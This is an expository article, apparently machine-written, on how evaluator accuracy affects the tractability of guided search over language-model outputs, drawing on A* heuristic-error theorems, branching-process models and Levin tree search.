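# How accurate an evaluator must be for guided search over language model outputs to be tractable

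## Searching for a good output with a fallible evaluator

Guided search is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. The model proposes pieces of text, a second program called the evaluator scores them, and a search procedure uses the scores to decide which pieces to keep, extend or throw away. The evaluator may be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a second language model, or a neural network trained to predict whether an answer is right. Engineers use guided search for mathematical problems, computer programs and formal proofs, where a single attempt often fails and one success among many attempts is enough.

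Most evaluators make mistakes, which can harm a search in two ways. Mistakes can slow the search down, in the worst case so much that its running time grows exponentially with the length of the text. They can also lead the search to the wrong output, because a larger set of candidates includes more bad ones that happen to score well. How accurate an evaluator must be depends on which harm one wants to avoid.

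### Generation as a walk down a tree

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To write, a program draws one piece, appends it and repeats. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as movement through an implicit tree. The prompt is the root, every partial output (or prefix) is a node, and every finished output is a leaf. This tree is called the prefix tree, and the model that proposes the continuations is called the base model. A step can be a single token (a word or part of one) or a whole line of reasoning. With H steps and b possible continuations at each, the tree has b^H leaves. The program never builds the whole tree, because it creates nodes only when the search visits them.

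Suppose the task is to solve 2(x + 3) = 14 in three steps, with two possible continuations each time:

```
2(x + 3) = 14                        value 0.36
├── 0.5  2x + 6 = 14                 value 0.72
│        ├── 0.8  2x = 8             value 0.90
│        │        ├── 0.9  x = 4     correct
│        │        └── 0.1  x = 6     wrong
│        └── 0.2  2x = 20            value 0
│                 └── (two leaves, both wrong)
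└── 0.5  2x + 3 = 14                 value 0
         └── (four leaves, all wrong)
```

The number in front of each step is the base model's probability of writing it. One leaf in eight is correct, and the base model reaches it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The step "2x + 3 = 14" is fatal: no correct leaf lies below it. (Real models do sometimes correct an earlier slip. In this small tree they never do.)

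### What an evaluator measures

An outcome evaluator scores leaves, and a process evaluator scores the nodes above them. The best outcome evaluator is an exact checker, which makes no mistakes about the property it tests. A proof checker is one example, but it certifies only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, which may not be the theorem the user intended.

Some process evaluators judge whether the steps so far are correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models (networks trained to score answers) that had learned from step-by-step labels with others that had learned only from labels on whole solutions. Each model picked the best of 500 finished answers to mathematical problems, and the models with step-by-step labels made better picks at every amount of training data. But a partial answer can be free of errors and still make no progress. For example, rewriting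 the equation above as 2(3 + x) = 14 is correct but doesn't help solve it. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) objects to using ordinary reward models on incomplete solutions because they may overlook where the steps lead.

The quantity that does capture where a path leads is the value function. For a partial output y₁…y_h it is

V(y₁…y_h) = E[ r(y₁…y_H) | y₁…y_h ],

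the expected final score r if the base model writes the rest. When the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the value is simply the chance that the base model finishes correctly, as in the tree above. It therefore describes the base model as much as the text. A partial proof that an expert would complete in one line has a value near zero if the base model almost never finds that line. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, work with a coarser ideal, a process evaluator that answers yes or no to whether any good completion exists. A node with one good completion in a billion would get a "yes" from it.

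Computing the value of a partial output exactly is usually infeasible (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*), so in practice searches use estimates. One can estimate the value by having the base model finish the partial output several times and averaging the scores, or by training a network on many such runs.

### The search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. It draws N finished outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, so it needs only an outcome evaluator.

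Step-by-step guided sampling builds one output, using a process evaluator at each step. It samples each continuation with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the score of the resulting prefix. At the root of the tree above, an exact value function gives weights of 0.5 × 0.72 and 0.5 × 0, so the sampler never takes the fatal step. Some versions also backtrack, erasing the last few steps and trying others.

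Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs. At each step, it extends each one in several ways, scores all the results, keeps the top few and permanently discards the rest. Best-first search keeps every open node on a list and always extends the one with the best score, so it can return to a branch it had left. A*, the classical version, ranks a node by f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h, the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost to a solution. If h never overestimates, A* returns a solution with the lowest possible cost, and the amount of work it does depends on how accurate h is. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys adaptations to language models, some of which learn h from data.

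Monte Carlo tree search walks repeatedly from the root to the edge of the explored tree. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for few visits. *AIRL-S* (2025) uses a bonus of 1.25 × √(ln P / n), where n is the number of visits to the branch and P is the number of visits to its parent node. At the edge, the search adds new steps, continues each to a finished output, scores that output, and uses the score to update the estimates along the path.

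Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, extend a population of partial outputs one step at a time. After each step, they draw a new population from the old one with replacement, weighting each member by its score, so high scorers tend to be duplicated and low scorers tend to be dropped. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, contrast this with beam search, which treats the scores as exact. Because resampling is random, a partial output with a mediocre score may still continue, which is useful when the score is wrong.

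### Fifty steps or 2^50 tries

Suppose an output has 50 steps, and at every step half of the continuations, by probability, are fatal. An output drawn blindly from the base model is good with probability 2^−50. Even with an exact checker to recognise success, a searcher needs about 2^50 tries, or 1.1 × 10^15, which would take 36 years at a million finished outputs per second. With an exact value function, the searcher never enters a fatal branch. It rejects half of the proposed continuations, so it draws about 100 to complete the 50 steps. Botta and colleagues prove the general form of this comparison for the case where exactly one string of H binary digits is good. Blind sampling then takes an expected H × 2^H calls to the base model, while step-by-step sampling with a perfect process evaluator takes 2H.

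Rohatgi and colleagues explain the gap through coverage, which measures how much more probable the desired outputs are under the target distribution than under the base model. In the 50-step example, this factor is 2 at each step and 2^50 for the whole output. The computation needed for search grows with the sum of the per-step factors, 100, when guidance is good, but with their product, 2^50, when it is not.

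Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the computation needed to solve it grows polynomially with its size rather than exponentially. Doubling the length to 100 steps increases the guided walk from 100 draws to 200, and blind sampling from about 10^15 tries to about 10^30. Because the definition concerns growth, it is only a rough guide to actual running time. For example, H^10 is polynomial in H, but at H = 50 it exceeds 2^50.

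Even with an exact checker of finished outputs, no known search procedure can be relied on to be tractable in general. Botta and colleagues show this by encoding the knapsack problem, which is to pick a subset of a list of weights that adds up exactly to a given total. Checking a finished answer takes one addition, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every list. The checker gives the search no guidance while an output is still being built. Real process evaluators give some, with errors, and it is an open question how far they can depart from the exact value function before the search grows from about 2H steps towards 2^H.

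### Wasted work and bad choices

An evaluator that underrates good partial outputs, or overrates hopeless ones, wastes computation. If the search prunes permanently, it can also fail outright, because once it has cut every branch leading to a correct output, further computation in that run cannot recover one. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, traced failed beam searches by two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics. They counted a partial solution as valid if the model could reach the right answer from it within a few attempts. Depending on the model and the problems, 77 to 89 per cent of the failures came at a step where the search had valid partial solutions but the evaluator ranked all of them too low to keep. In the rest, the base model had produced no valid candidate at some step. Pruning is safe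 only if the evaluator rejects nothing but hopeless partial outputs, and Hariri and colleagues note that learned evaluators generally do not guarantee this.

Search can also fail through exploitation, where it finishes but returns a bad output because the evaluator overrates it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in beam search with a noisy scorer. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be well above the typical one, so the best score among the wrong candidates rises as the search compares more candidates. If only one candidate is right, its score does not rise in this way. Past some point, a wider search can therefore lower the true quality of the output even as the winning score keeps rising.

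Either failure can happen without the other. Blind sampling with an exact checker never returns a bad output, but in the example above it takes 36 years. A search guided by an evaluator that gives the highest score to every prefix written in a confident tone would finish in 50 steps, but its answer might be bad.

### Why "90% accurate" is not enough

An evaluator's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct on some test set. Suppose two evaluators are tested on a set of outputs, half of them good. The lenient one accepts every good output and 20% of the bad ones, while the strict one rejects every bad output and 20% of the good ones. Both are 90% accurate. Each then filters the outputs of a base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The strict evaluator's false rejects raise the average number of attempts needed to get an accepted output from 100, with a perfect evaluator,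 to 125, but that output is always good. The lenient evaluator accepts an output after about five attempts on average, but its false accepts mean that output is bad 95% of the time.

The rarity of good outputs does much of the damage here. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a searcher who draws N outputs and submits one at random from those the evaluator accepts. Let p be the share of good outputs, t the rate at which the evaluator accepts good ones and f its false-accept rate. The chance of accepting any given output is s = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a good one is

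(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Drawing more outputs pushes the second factor towards 1 and leaves the first alone. That first factor, the precision, is a ceiling on success. For an evaluator that is right nine times in ten on good and bad outputs alike (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), it falls quickly as good outputs become rarer:

| Share of good outputs | Ceiling on success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
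| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

An answer that passes only after many failed attempts deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for mathematical problems, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in programming tasks checked by unit tests. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a program that passes on one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be a false positive.

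Where a process evaluator's errors fall in the tree also matters. A binary tree 50 steps deep has more than 10^15 nodes, and the path to a given good output runs through only 50 of them. An evaluator that is right on 90 per cent of all nodes could judge all 50 correctly or none of them. If there is only one good output, a single false rejection at the first step makes the search miss it, whereas a false acceptance deep inside a branch that the search has already abandoned has no effect. If the errors are instead scattered at random, so that each correct step has a 10 per cent chance of permanent rejection, the good path survives with probability 0.9^50, or about one in 200. Similarly, small errors in graded scores can build up along an output.

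Finally, a majority vote helps less when judges make the same errors. If nine judges each accept a bad answer one time in ten, independently, a majority of them will accept it less than once in a thousand times. Actual judges are far from independent. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

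## Worst-case theorems for best-first search with inaccurate heuristics

Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have studied how accurate an evaluator must be for A* search, mostly on puzzles and planning problems. The evaluator in A* is the heuristic. Search effort is measured by the number of nodes expanded, where expanding a node means creating its children. Most of the theorems describe the worst case, in which the size of the errors is limited but they occur wherever they do the most harm.

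### The nodes A* must expand

A* repeatedly expands the open node with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken to reach the node and h is the estimated number of steps remaining. If the heuristic is perfect, f is the length of the shortest solution that passes through the node. When there is a single shortest solution, at depth H, f equals H at every node on the path to it and is higher at every node off that path, so A* expands only the nodes on the path.

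With an imperfect heuristic, the amount of work A* does depends on a threshold M. Each path to a solution has a highest value of f, and M is the lowest of these maxima. Dinh, Russell and Su (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, build on two facts about M that Dechter and Pearl published in 1985. A* never expands a node whose f exceeds M, and it must expand every node that it can reach through nodes with f below M.

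Errors in both directions therefore add work. An overestimate on the path to a solution can raise M, and underestimates elsewhere put more nodes below M. If the heuristic never overestimates, M equals H, so A* returns a shortest solution. If it overestimates by at most a fraction e, M is at most (1 + e)H, and so is the length of the solution that A* returns.

### Errors in steps and errors in per cent

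Pohl (1969), in *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search*, analysed a binary tree with a single goal at depth H. Pohl measured distance along the branches in either direction, so a step off the correct path leads one step farther from the goal. With a perfect heuristic, each wrong step thus adds 2 to f, one for the step itself and one for the extra distance. Now let the heuristic be wrong by up to E steps. The worst arrangement adds E to the estimate at every node on the correct path and subtracts E everywhere else. That gives wrong branches a head start of 2E, enough for E wrong steps, and A* explores a side tree of depth E at every fork. In total it visits at most

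2^E × H + 1 nodes.

For H = 100, the search expands 801 nodes at an error of three steps and 102,401 at an error of ten. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the error but, for a fixed error, only linearly with H. Pohl's 1977 paper is the usual reference for this result. The count also depends on the branching factor. With b continuations at each node, it is b^E × H + 1, or 12.5 million for b = 50, H = 100 and an error of three steps.

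Pohl also analyzed a search that ignores g and ranks nodes by h alone. Each wrong step then adds only 1 to the score, so the side trees grow almost twice as deep, and the worst case becomes 2^(2E−1) × H + 1. At an error of ten steps, this is 52 million nodes, compared with 102,401 when the search includes g.

Requiring the error to stay within a few steps, however long the solution, is a severe demand. *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?* (Gaschnig, 1977) related the worst-case number of nodes visited to relative error, the error as a fraction of the true distance. Its formula predicted the performance of one heuristic for the 8-puzzle (eight sliding tiles in a 3 × 3 frame) reasonably well. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) recounts that Gaschnig also showed A* stays polynomial if the absolute error grows no faster than the logarithm of the distance. Pohl's formula shows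 why. If E = c × log₂ H, then 2^E = H^c, and the search visits about H^(c+1) nodes.

An error that stays at a fixed percentage is too large to keep search tractable in the worst case. Gaschnig's 1979 thesis proved that if a heuristic never overestimates but may fall short by a fraction e, the worst-case search time is at least of the order of b^(eH/(2−e)). This form of the bound is from *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh, Dinh and colleagues, 2012). For b = 2 and e = 0.2, the expression is about 2,200 at H = 100 and about 10^33 at H = 1,000.

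The boundary falls in the same place when errors are random instead of placed by an adversary. *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981), a survey, reports that for random underestimates in a tree with one goal, the average search time is polynomial if and only if the heuristic has logarithmic precision. The average is exponential if the relative error at every node exceeds some fixed amount with probability greater than 1/b. Later authors usually cite Pearl's 1984 textbook, *Heuristics*, for the average case.

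All these results assume a tree with a single goal and a branching factor that stays constant as problems grow. Pohl conceded in 1969 that real problem spaces are usually not trees, because they contain loops and alternative routes to the same solution.

### Trees with many solutions

Dinh, Russell and Su dropped the assumption of a single goal. Their tree is infinite, with b branches at every node, and any set of nodes may be solutions as long as the first lies at depth H. The heuristic may be too high or too low by a fraction e of the true remaining distance. Dinh and colleagues proved that A* then expands at most

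2b^(2eH) + H × N

nodes, where N is the number of near-optimal solutions, meaning those at depth less than (1 + 2e)H.

The proof is short. Take a node at depth g that does not lead to any near-optimal solution. At least (1 + 2e)H − g steps remain from there, and the heuristic can understate this number by at most a fraction e. Therefore

f ≥ g + (1 − e) × ((1 + 2e)H − g) = (1 + e − 2e²)H + eg.

A* expands the node only if f is at most M, and M is at most (1 + e)H. Combining the two gives eg ≤ 2e²H, or g ≤ 2eH. At depths greater than 2eH, A* therefore expands only nodes on paths to near-optimal solutions, at most H nodes per solution. At shallower depths it may expand every node, at most 2b^(2eH) in total. Detours end because the heuristic's error affects only the estimate of the steps ahead, while g is the exact number of steps already taken.

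If the heuristic never overestimates, M falls from (1 + e)H to H, and the same argument halves the exponent, to eH. The first term of each bound grows as follows for b = 2 and H = 100:

| Relative error e | Errors in both directions | No overestimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 2,048 | 64 |
| 10% | 2.1 million | 2,048 |
| 20% | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.1 million |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10^30 | 2.3 × 10^15 |

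The last figure in the middle column is as large as the whole tree down to depth 100, so at that error the theorem guarantees no improvement on blind search. The figures in the right-hand column are smaller because those heuristics never overestimate, but rescaling a heuristic does not achieve the same reduction. Dividing a heuristic with errors of up to e in both directions by 1 + e removes the overestimates but leaves underestimates of up to 2e/(1 + e), which is nearly 2e, so the exponent hardly changes. A* does now return a shortest solution, because only overestimates can make the solution longer. In their 2012 article, Dinh and colleagues treat the two kinds of error separately and find that the exponent depends on their sum.

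With a 5 per cent error and two continuations per step, the node count rises from 2,048 at H = 100 to 2.1 million at H = 200 and 2.2 × 10^12 at H = 400. With 50 continuations per step, the count is already 2 × 10^17 at H = 100.

To keep the first term polynomial, say below 2H^c for some fixed power c, the heuristic needs b^(2eH) ≤ H^c. Taking logarithms gives

e ≤ c × log_b H / (2H).

The permitted relative error thus shrinks in proportion to log H / H. For b = 2 and c = 2, it is 6.6 per cent at H = 100, 1 per cent at H = 1,000 and 0.13 per cent at H = 10,000. At the root, those errors are about 7, 10 and 13 steps. Gaschnig found the same logarithmic allowance for a single goal. This allowance guarantees a polynomial total only if the number of near-optimal solutions is also polynomial.

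### How tight the bound is

To see whether A* needs this much work, Dinh, Russell and Su placed the solutions at random. Each node is a solution with probability b^(−H), so on average one solution appears at depth H. For large H, with high probability, A* then expands at most 16H^4 × b^(2eH) nodes with any heuristic within the permitted error. They also built a heuristic that forces A* to expand at least b^(2eH − 2(1+e)√H) / 8 nodes. This heuristic overestimates the distance at nodes close to a solution and underestimates it at all others, so A* must pass through an overestimated node to reach any solution.

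For a fixed percentage error and growing H, the term 2eH outgrows the square-root term, so the number of nodes must grow exponentially. At moderate lengths the two bounds are far apart. With b = 2, H = 100 and e = 0.2, the lower bound is about 8,000 nodes, while the upper bound in the table is 2.2 × 10^12. The lower bound is uninformative for relative errors smaller than about 1/√H, so the argument that an error of order log H / H is necessary, as well as sufficient, depends on the older results for a single goal.

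The random trees have few near-optimal solutions, but Dinh, Russell and Su also constructed a tree with many. All solutions shallower than (1 + e)H lie below one child of the root, and outside that child's branch every node at depth (1 + e)H is a solution. The heuristic overestimates the distance to a solution from that child and underestimates it everywhere else. A* expands at least b^((1+e)H − 2) nodes. For b = 2, H = 100 and e = 0.05, that is about 10^31, which is more than the number of nodes down to the depth of the best solution. The upper bound still holds because N is very large.

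The 2012 article gives a simpler version in which the error can be arbitrarily small. Suppose that nearly every path leads to a solution at depth H and that the heuristic understates the remaining distance by 1 per cent. At depth g the score is f = H − 0.01 × (H − g), which rises slowly with depth. The shallowest open node therefore always has the lowest score, so A* searches the tree level by level and expands at least b^(H−1) nodes. Following almost any path down from the root would reach a shortest solution in H steps.

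Outside such constructions, accuracy seems to help about as much as the theory predicts. Dinh and colleagues ran A* on hard knapsack problems, using heuristics from an approximation algorithm whose error they could set. For most problems, the logarithm of the number of expanded nodes rose almost linearly with the error, at least for errors between 50 and 100 per cent. In a second experiment, on completing partly filled Latin squares (grids in which every row and column contains each number once), the effective branching factor was about (2n)^(0.8e), where 2n is the number of moves available at each node. The heuristics in that experiment came from known answers, so it tests the formula but doesn't show much about how to obtain an accurate heuristic, which can be hard. For sliding-tile puzzles, the best provable method the article cites guarantees solutions within a factor of 19 of the shortest.

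Richard Korf and colleagues had earlier concluded instead that a heuristic reduces the effective depth of the search but not its branching factor, so it saves a constant factor. Dinh and colleagues reply that this analysis assumes a fixed distribution of heuristic values deep in the tree, an assumption that accurate heuristics violate. Under both analyses, search effort remains exponential when the heuristic has a constant percentage error.

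### Almost perfect heuristics in planning

Helmert and Röger asked how A* performs on standard planning problems with a heuristic that is always exactly c steps too low, or zero where the true distance is less than c. By Pohl's theorem, this search should be easy because the absolute error is constant. They counted the nodes that any search of this type must examine to rule out a shorter plan.

One of their domains is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The seventh task in the standard set has 16 balls, and its shortest plan takes 47 steps. With a heuristic that is one step too low, A* must expand at least 5,046,269 states, according to the counts in a workshop version of the paper, Helmert and Röger (2007). With an error of three steps the count is 10,092,510, which is all but 34 of the states the robot can reach. The counts for an error of one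 grow as follows:

| Gripper task | Balls | Shortest plan | States expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 steps | 125 |
| 3 | 8 | 23 steps | 5,885 |
| 5 | 12 | 35 steps | 188,413 |
| 7 | 16 | 47 steps | 5,046,269 |

This happens because the robot can carry the balls across in any order, so half of all reachable states lie on some shortest plan. At each of these states, a perfect heuristic gives f = 47, and one that is a step too low gives 46. A* must expand every node it can reach with f below 47 to rule out a 46-step plan. Helmert and Röger note that once the error reaches three steps, the heuristic has practically no advantage over a breadth-first search that skips repeated states. They prove similar results for elevators that collect passengers and for stacks of blocks, and argue that many other planning domains behave the same way.

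Pohl's theorem doesn't apply here because many paths in Gripper lead to the same state. For example, many sequences of moves can put the same five balls in the second room, and each may continue to the goal. Helmert and Röger say it is critical to Pohl's result that paths don't meet in this way, and they observe that all the common planning benchmarks violate this condition.

The exponential search effort also depends on requiring a shortest plan. Planners that accept any plan solve all 20 Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while the two leading optimal planners of the time solved at most eight. Helmert and Röger say the main difficulty is proving that no shorter plan exists, since finding a shortest plan is comparatively easy. They add that a program that treats the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper tasks in polynomial time. The exponential effort is therefore specific to certain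 kinds of problem and search. Dinh and Dinh (2013) take this view in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, classifying the negative results as belonging to particular planning domains or to contrived spaces with an overwhelming number of solutions.

### Which assumptions hold in a prefix tree

In a prefix tree, paths never meet, because different partial texts are different nodes even if they express the same thing. The branching factor is also fixed if the search samples a fixed number of continuations at each step. In these two respects, the prefix tree is closer to Pohl's model than to Gripper.

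The assumption of a single goal usually fails, however, and the problem returns in another form. Suppose a proof needs 16 independent lemmas, which may come in any order. In a graph of logical states, different orders would lead to the same states, as they do in Gripper. In a prefix tree, each order is a separate path to its own correct leaf, so there are 16!, or about 2 × 10^13, correct proofs of the same length. Dinh and colleagues (2012) describe this conversion for search graphs in general. The graph unrolls into a tree with one node for every path, and A* expands at least as many nodes on the tree as on the graph. Paths that met in the graph now count in the bound as additional near-optimal solutions.

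However, someone who asks a language model for a proof seldom needs the shortest one. A search that may stop at any correct output has no reason to expand every node with f below H, so it need not rank by g + h. If it ranked by h alone, the Gripper heuristic of the previous section would lead it almost straight to a goal, because every step in the right direction lowers h by one until the goal is very near. But Pohl's formulas show that leaving out g roughly doubles the exponent if the errors are irregular and there is only one goal.

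The theorems also assume, optimistically, that the heuristic detects every dead end. A prefix with no correct completion is infinitely far from a solution, so any finite estimate for it has infinite error. Helmert and Röger note that their almost perfect heuristics detect all such states by definition, and the same is true of any heuristic with bounded relative error in the trees of Dinh, Russell and Su. The theorems therefore don't cover a learned process evaluator that sometimes misses a fatal step, however accurate it is elsewhere.

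One can adapt Pohl's count to an evaluator that scores the path to the only correct output perfectly but detects a fatal step only j steps after it happens. In the worst case, the search explores a side tree of depth j at every fork and visits b^j × H + 1 nodes. With b = 2 and H = 100, that is about 13,000 nodes for a delay of seven steps and about 10^11 for a delay of 30. The number of nodes stays polynomial in H only if the delay grows at most logarithmically with H.

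Uneven step costs increase the number of nodes a search may expand. The general version of Dinh and colleagues' bound replaces H in the exponent with the cost of the best solution divided by the smallest step cost. Wilt and Ruml found that A* and related searches expanded more nodes on common benchmarks as they increased the ratio of the largest action cost to the smallest. If a search uses the negative logarithm of a token's probability as its step cost, a token with a probability of 0.999 has a cost of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a cost of 4.6. The smallest step cost is then close to zero, which makes the bound useless. Process evaluators also usually estimate a chance of success rather than a number of steps, and different theorems apply to errors in those estimates.

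### A guarantee without an evaluator

The base model's own probabilities can guide a search. Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lelis, Lattimore and Weber introduced in 2018, needs no heuristic. It always expands the open node with the lowest ratio g/π, where g is the node's depth and π is the probability that the base model writes the path to it. The number of expansions before it reaches a solution is at most

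g(s) / π(s),

for whichever solution s makes this ratio smallest. In words, it is the depth of the solution divided by the model's probability of writing it.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, adapt the method to language models and give a short proof that the search expands at most C nodes before the solution, where C is the solution's ratio of depth g to probability π. Each node expanded before the solution has g/π ≤ C, so its depth is at most C × π. Each also lies on a path from the root to a leaf of the expanded tree, and that path contains no more expanded nodes than the leaf's depth. The total number of expanded nodes is therefore at most C times the sum of the leaves' probabilities. No leaf lies below another, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives the bound.

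If the base model gives every step of a 50-step solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of 0.5 per cent and the bound is about 9,700 expansions. If it gives every step 0.5, the bound is 5.6 × 10^16. The bound is polynomial in the number of steps H only if the solution's probability π is at least H^(−c) for some fixed c, so the average probability per step (the geometric mean) must be at least about 1 − c × ln H / H. For c = 2, that is 91 per cent at H = 100 and 98.6 per cent at H = 1,000. Without an evaluator, the base model must therefore meet a condition of the same log H / H form as the one A* imposes on its heuristic.

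Blind sampling with an exact checker comes close to this guarantee. If P is the combined probability of all correct outputs of length H, sampling takes H/P steps on average. With only one correct output, this average equals the Levin bound, although Levin tree search never repeats a path and its bound holds with certainty. With many correct outputs, sampling's average can be lower than the Levin bound, because every correct output adds to P. For example, if there are a thousand correct outputs, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling needs about 1,000 attempts on average, while the Levin bound is equivalent to a million attempts.

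In Pendurkar and Sharon's version, each step is a whole line of reasoning. The search samples at most three continuations per node and removes duplicates. The bound therefore covers only outputs in this sampled tree, and it gives no guarantee if the sampling misses a necessary step. It also counts expansions only up to the first finished output, right or wrong. The experiments also stop at that output, without checking it.

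Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a depth-first search that always follows the highest-scoring continuation. They tested four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on rearranging blocks, deducing conclusions from stated rules, and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. In the first two domains, the depth-first search's score combined the base model's probability with the model's judgement, from a second query, of whether the step was valid. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 combinations of model and task and equally accurate in the other seven. The largest difference was on the deduction task with the 8-billion-parameter model, where Levin tree search scored 70.4 per cent and depth-first search scored 49.0 per cent.

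The two methods also explore in a different order, so this doesn't show that the self-evaluation was useless. On the sorting task, neither method used an evaluator, and Levin tree search still did better with three of the four models. After a wrong first step, depth-first search tends to finish the whole branch before turning back, whereas Levin tree search leaves an improbable branch once its ratio g/π rises and another branch has a lower one.

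Accuracy remained low on longer problems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Levin tree search solved 33.3 per cent of two-step block problems, 17.8 per cent of six-step problems and 6.5 per cent of twelve-step problems. Pendurkar and Sharon set the budget so that the depth-first search could reach a finished output on every problem. Levin tree search typically needs a larger budget to reach its best accuracy, so some of its failures may be searches that ran out of budget rather than finished plans that were wrong.

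## Models in which the evaluator errs at random

Worst-case theorems assume that each error occurs where it does the most harm. A milder assumption is that the evaluator errs at random, at a fixed rate and independently at every node. Under that assumption, one can calculate the error rate at which search stops being tractable.

### How far a wrong branch grows

Suppose the evaluator accepts or rejects each partial output, and the search explores every accepted node. All b continuations of a hopeless prefix are hopeless too. If the evaluator accepts each of them with probability a, a wrong node has ba accepted children on average, (ba)² accepted grandchildren, and so on. Mathematicians call this a branching process. When ba is below 1, the whole wrong branch contains on average

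1 + ba + (ba)² + … = 1 / (1 − ba)

nodes, however long the outputs are. When ba is above 1, the number of accepted nodes grows exponentially with depth.

With b = 10 and H = 50, a false-accept rate of 5 per cent gives ba = 0.5, and an accepted wrong branch contains 2 nodes on average. Each step of the correct path has nine wrong siblings, of which the evaluator accepts 0.45 on average, so the search visits about 95 nodes, 50 of them correct. At 10 per cent, ba is 1, a wrong branch gains one node per level on average, and the search visits about 1,200 nodes. At 20 per cent, ba is 2, and a wrong branch has on average about 2^50 accepted nodes fifty levels down, although about 16 per cent of wrong branches die out by chance.

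The search is therefore tractable if a is at most 1/b, as in Pearl's average-case result for A*. This threshold depends heavily on b. With 1,000 continuations per node, the evaluator can accept at most one in a thousand bad continuations. A search that samples four continuations per step remains tractable if the evaluator accepts 25 per cent of bad ones, but it may fail to sample a correct one. The threshold doesn't depend on H, whereas the relative error that the worst-case A* bounds permit shrinks as solutions get longer.

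### Whether the correct path survives

The tolerable rate of false rejections falls as the output gets longer, whereas the tolerable rate of false acceptances depends on the number of continuations and falls as that number grows. If the evaluator rejects each correct step with probability r, and the search prunes permanently, a single correct path of H steps survives with probability (1 − r)^H. Lowering r from 10 to 2 per cent raises the chance for a 50-step path from 0.005 to 0.36. For the path to have an even chance of surviving, r must be below about 0.69/H, which is 1.4 per cent for 50 steps and 0.14 per cent for 500. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survival formula for learned evaluators in puzzle solvers, counting only the steps at which the solver has a choice.

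Having several correct continuations at each step changes this completely. Suppose every correct node has two correct continuations, and let x be the probability that the evaluator eventually cuts every correct path below a node. Each continuation fails either because the evaluator rejects it or because all paths below it fail later, so

x = (r + (1 − r)x)².

When the false-reject rate r is below one half, the relevant solution is x = (r/(1 − r))², where x is the probability that no correct path survives. At a false-reject rate of 10 per cent, x is 1.2 per cent, so the chance that a correct path survives is 98.8 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. At a false-reject rate of 40 per cent, that chance is still 56 per cent. With c correct continuations per node, correct paths can survive to any depth as long as r is below 1 − 1/c.

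### Searching with permanently noisy advice

A search can also combine evidence from many nodes before deciding where to go. Boczkowski, Feige and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice*, worked out how much error such a search can tolerate. Their searcher starts at the root of a tree and looks for a treasure at an unknown node. Every node except the treasure's holds a pointer, called advice, to its parent or one of its children. With probability 1 − q, the pointer leads one step closer to the treasure. With probability q, the node is faulty and points to a random neighbour. The advice never changes, so the searcher learns nothing new by checking the same node again. A node's degree, Δ, is its number of neighbours, which is b + 1 for a node with a parent and b children.

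The expected number of moves changes abruptly when q is near 1/√Δ. Above this threshold, every search method needs a number of moves that grows exponentially with the depth of the treasure, at least on a tree where all nodes have the same degree. Below it, an algorithm by Boczkowski and colleagues takes an expected number of moves proportional to H√Δ.

The lower bound comes from counting rivals. Put the treasure at a leaf at depth H. About b^H other leaves lie at a distance of 2H from it, in branches that separate at the root. Only the pointers on the path between a rival and the treasure can tell the two apart, because every other pointer is equally likely in either case. If all the nodes on that path are faulty, which has a probability of about q^(2H), the rival can look at least as good as the treasure. The expected number of such rivals is therefore about

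b^H × q^(2H) = (bq²)^H,

which grows exponentially once q exceeds 1/√b. Seeing all the advice in advance would not help.

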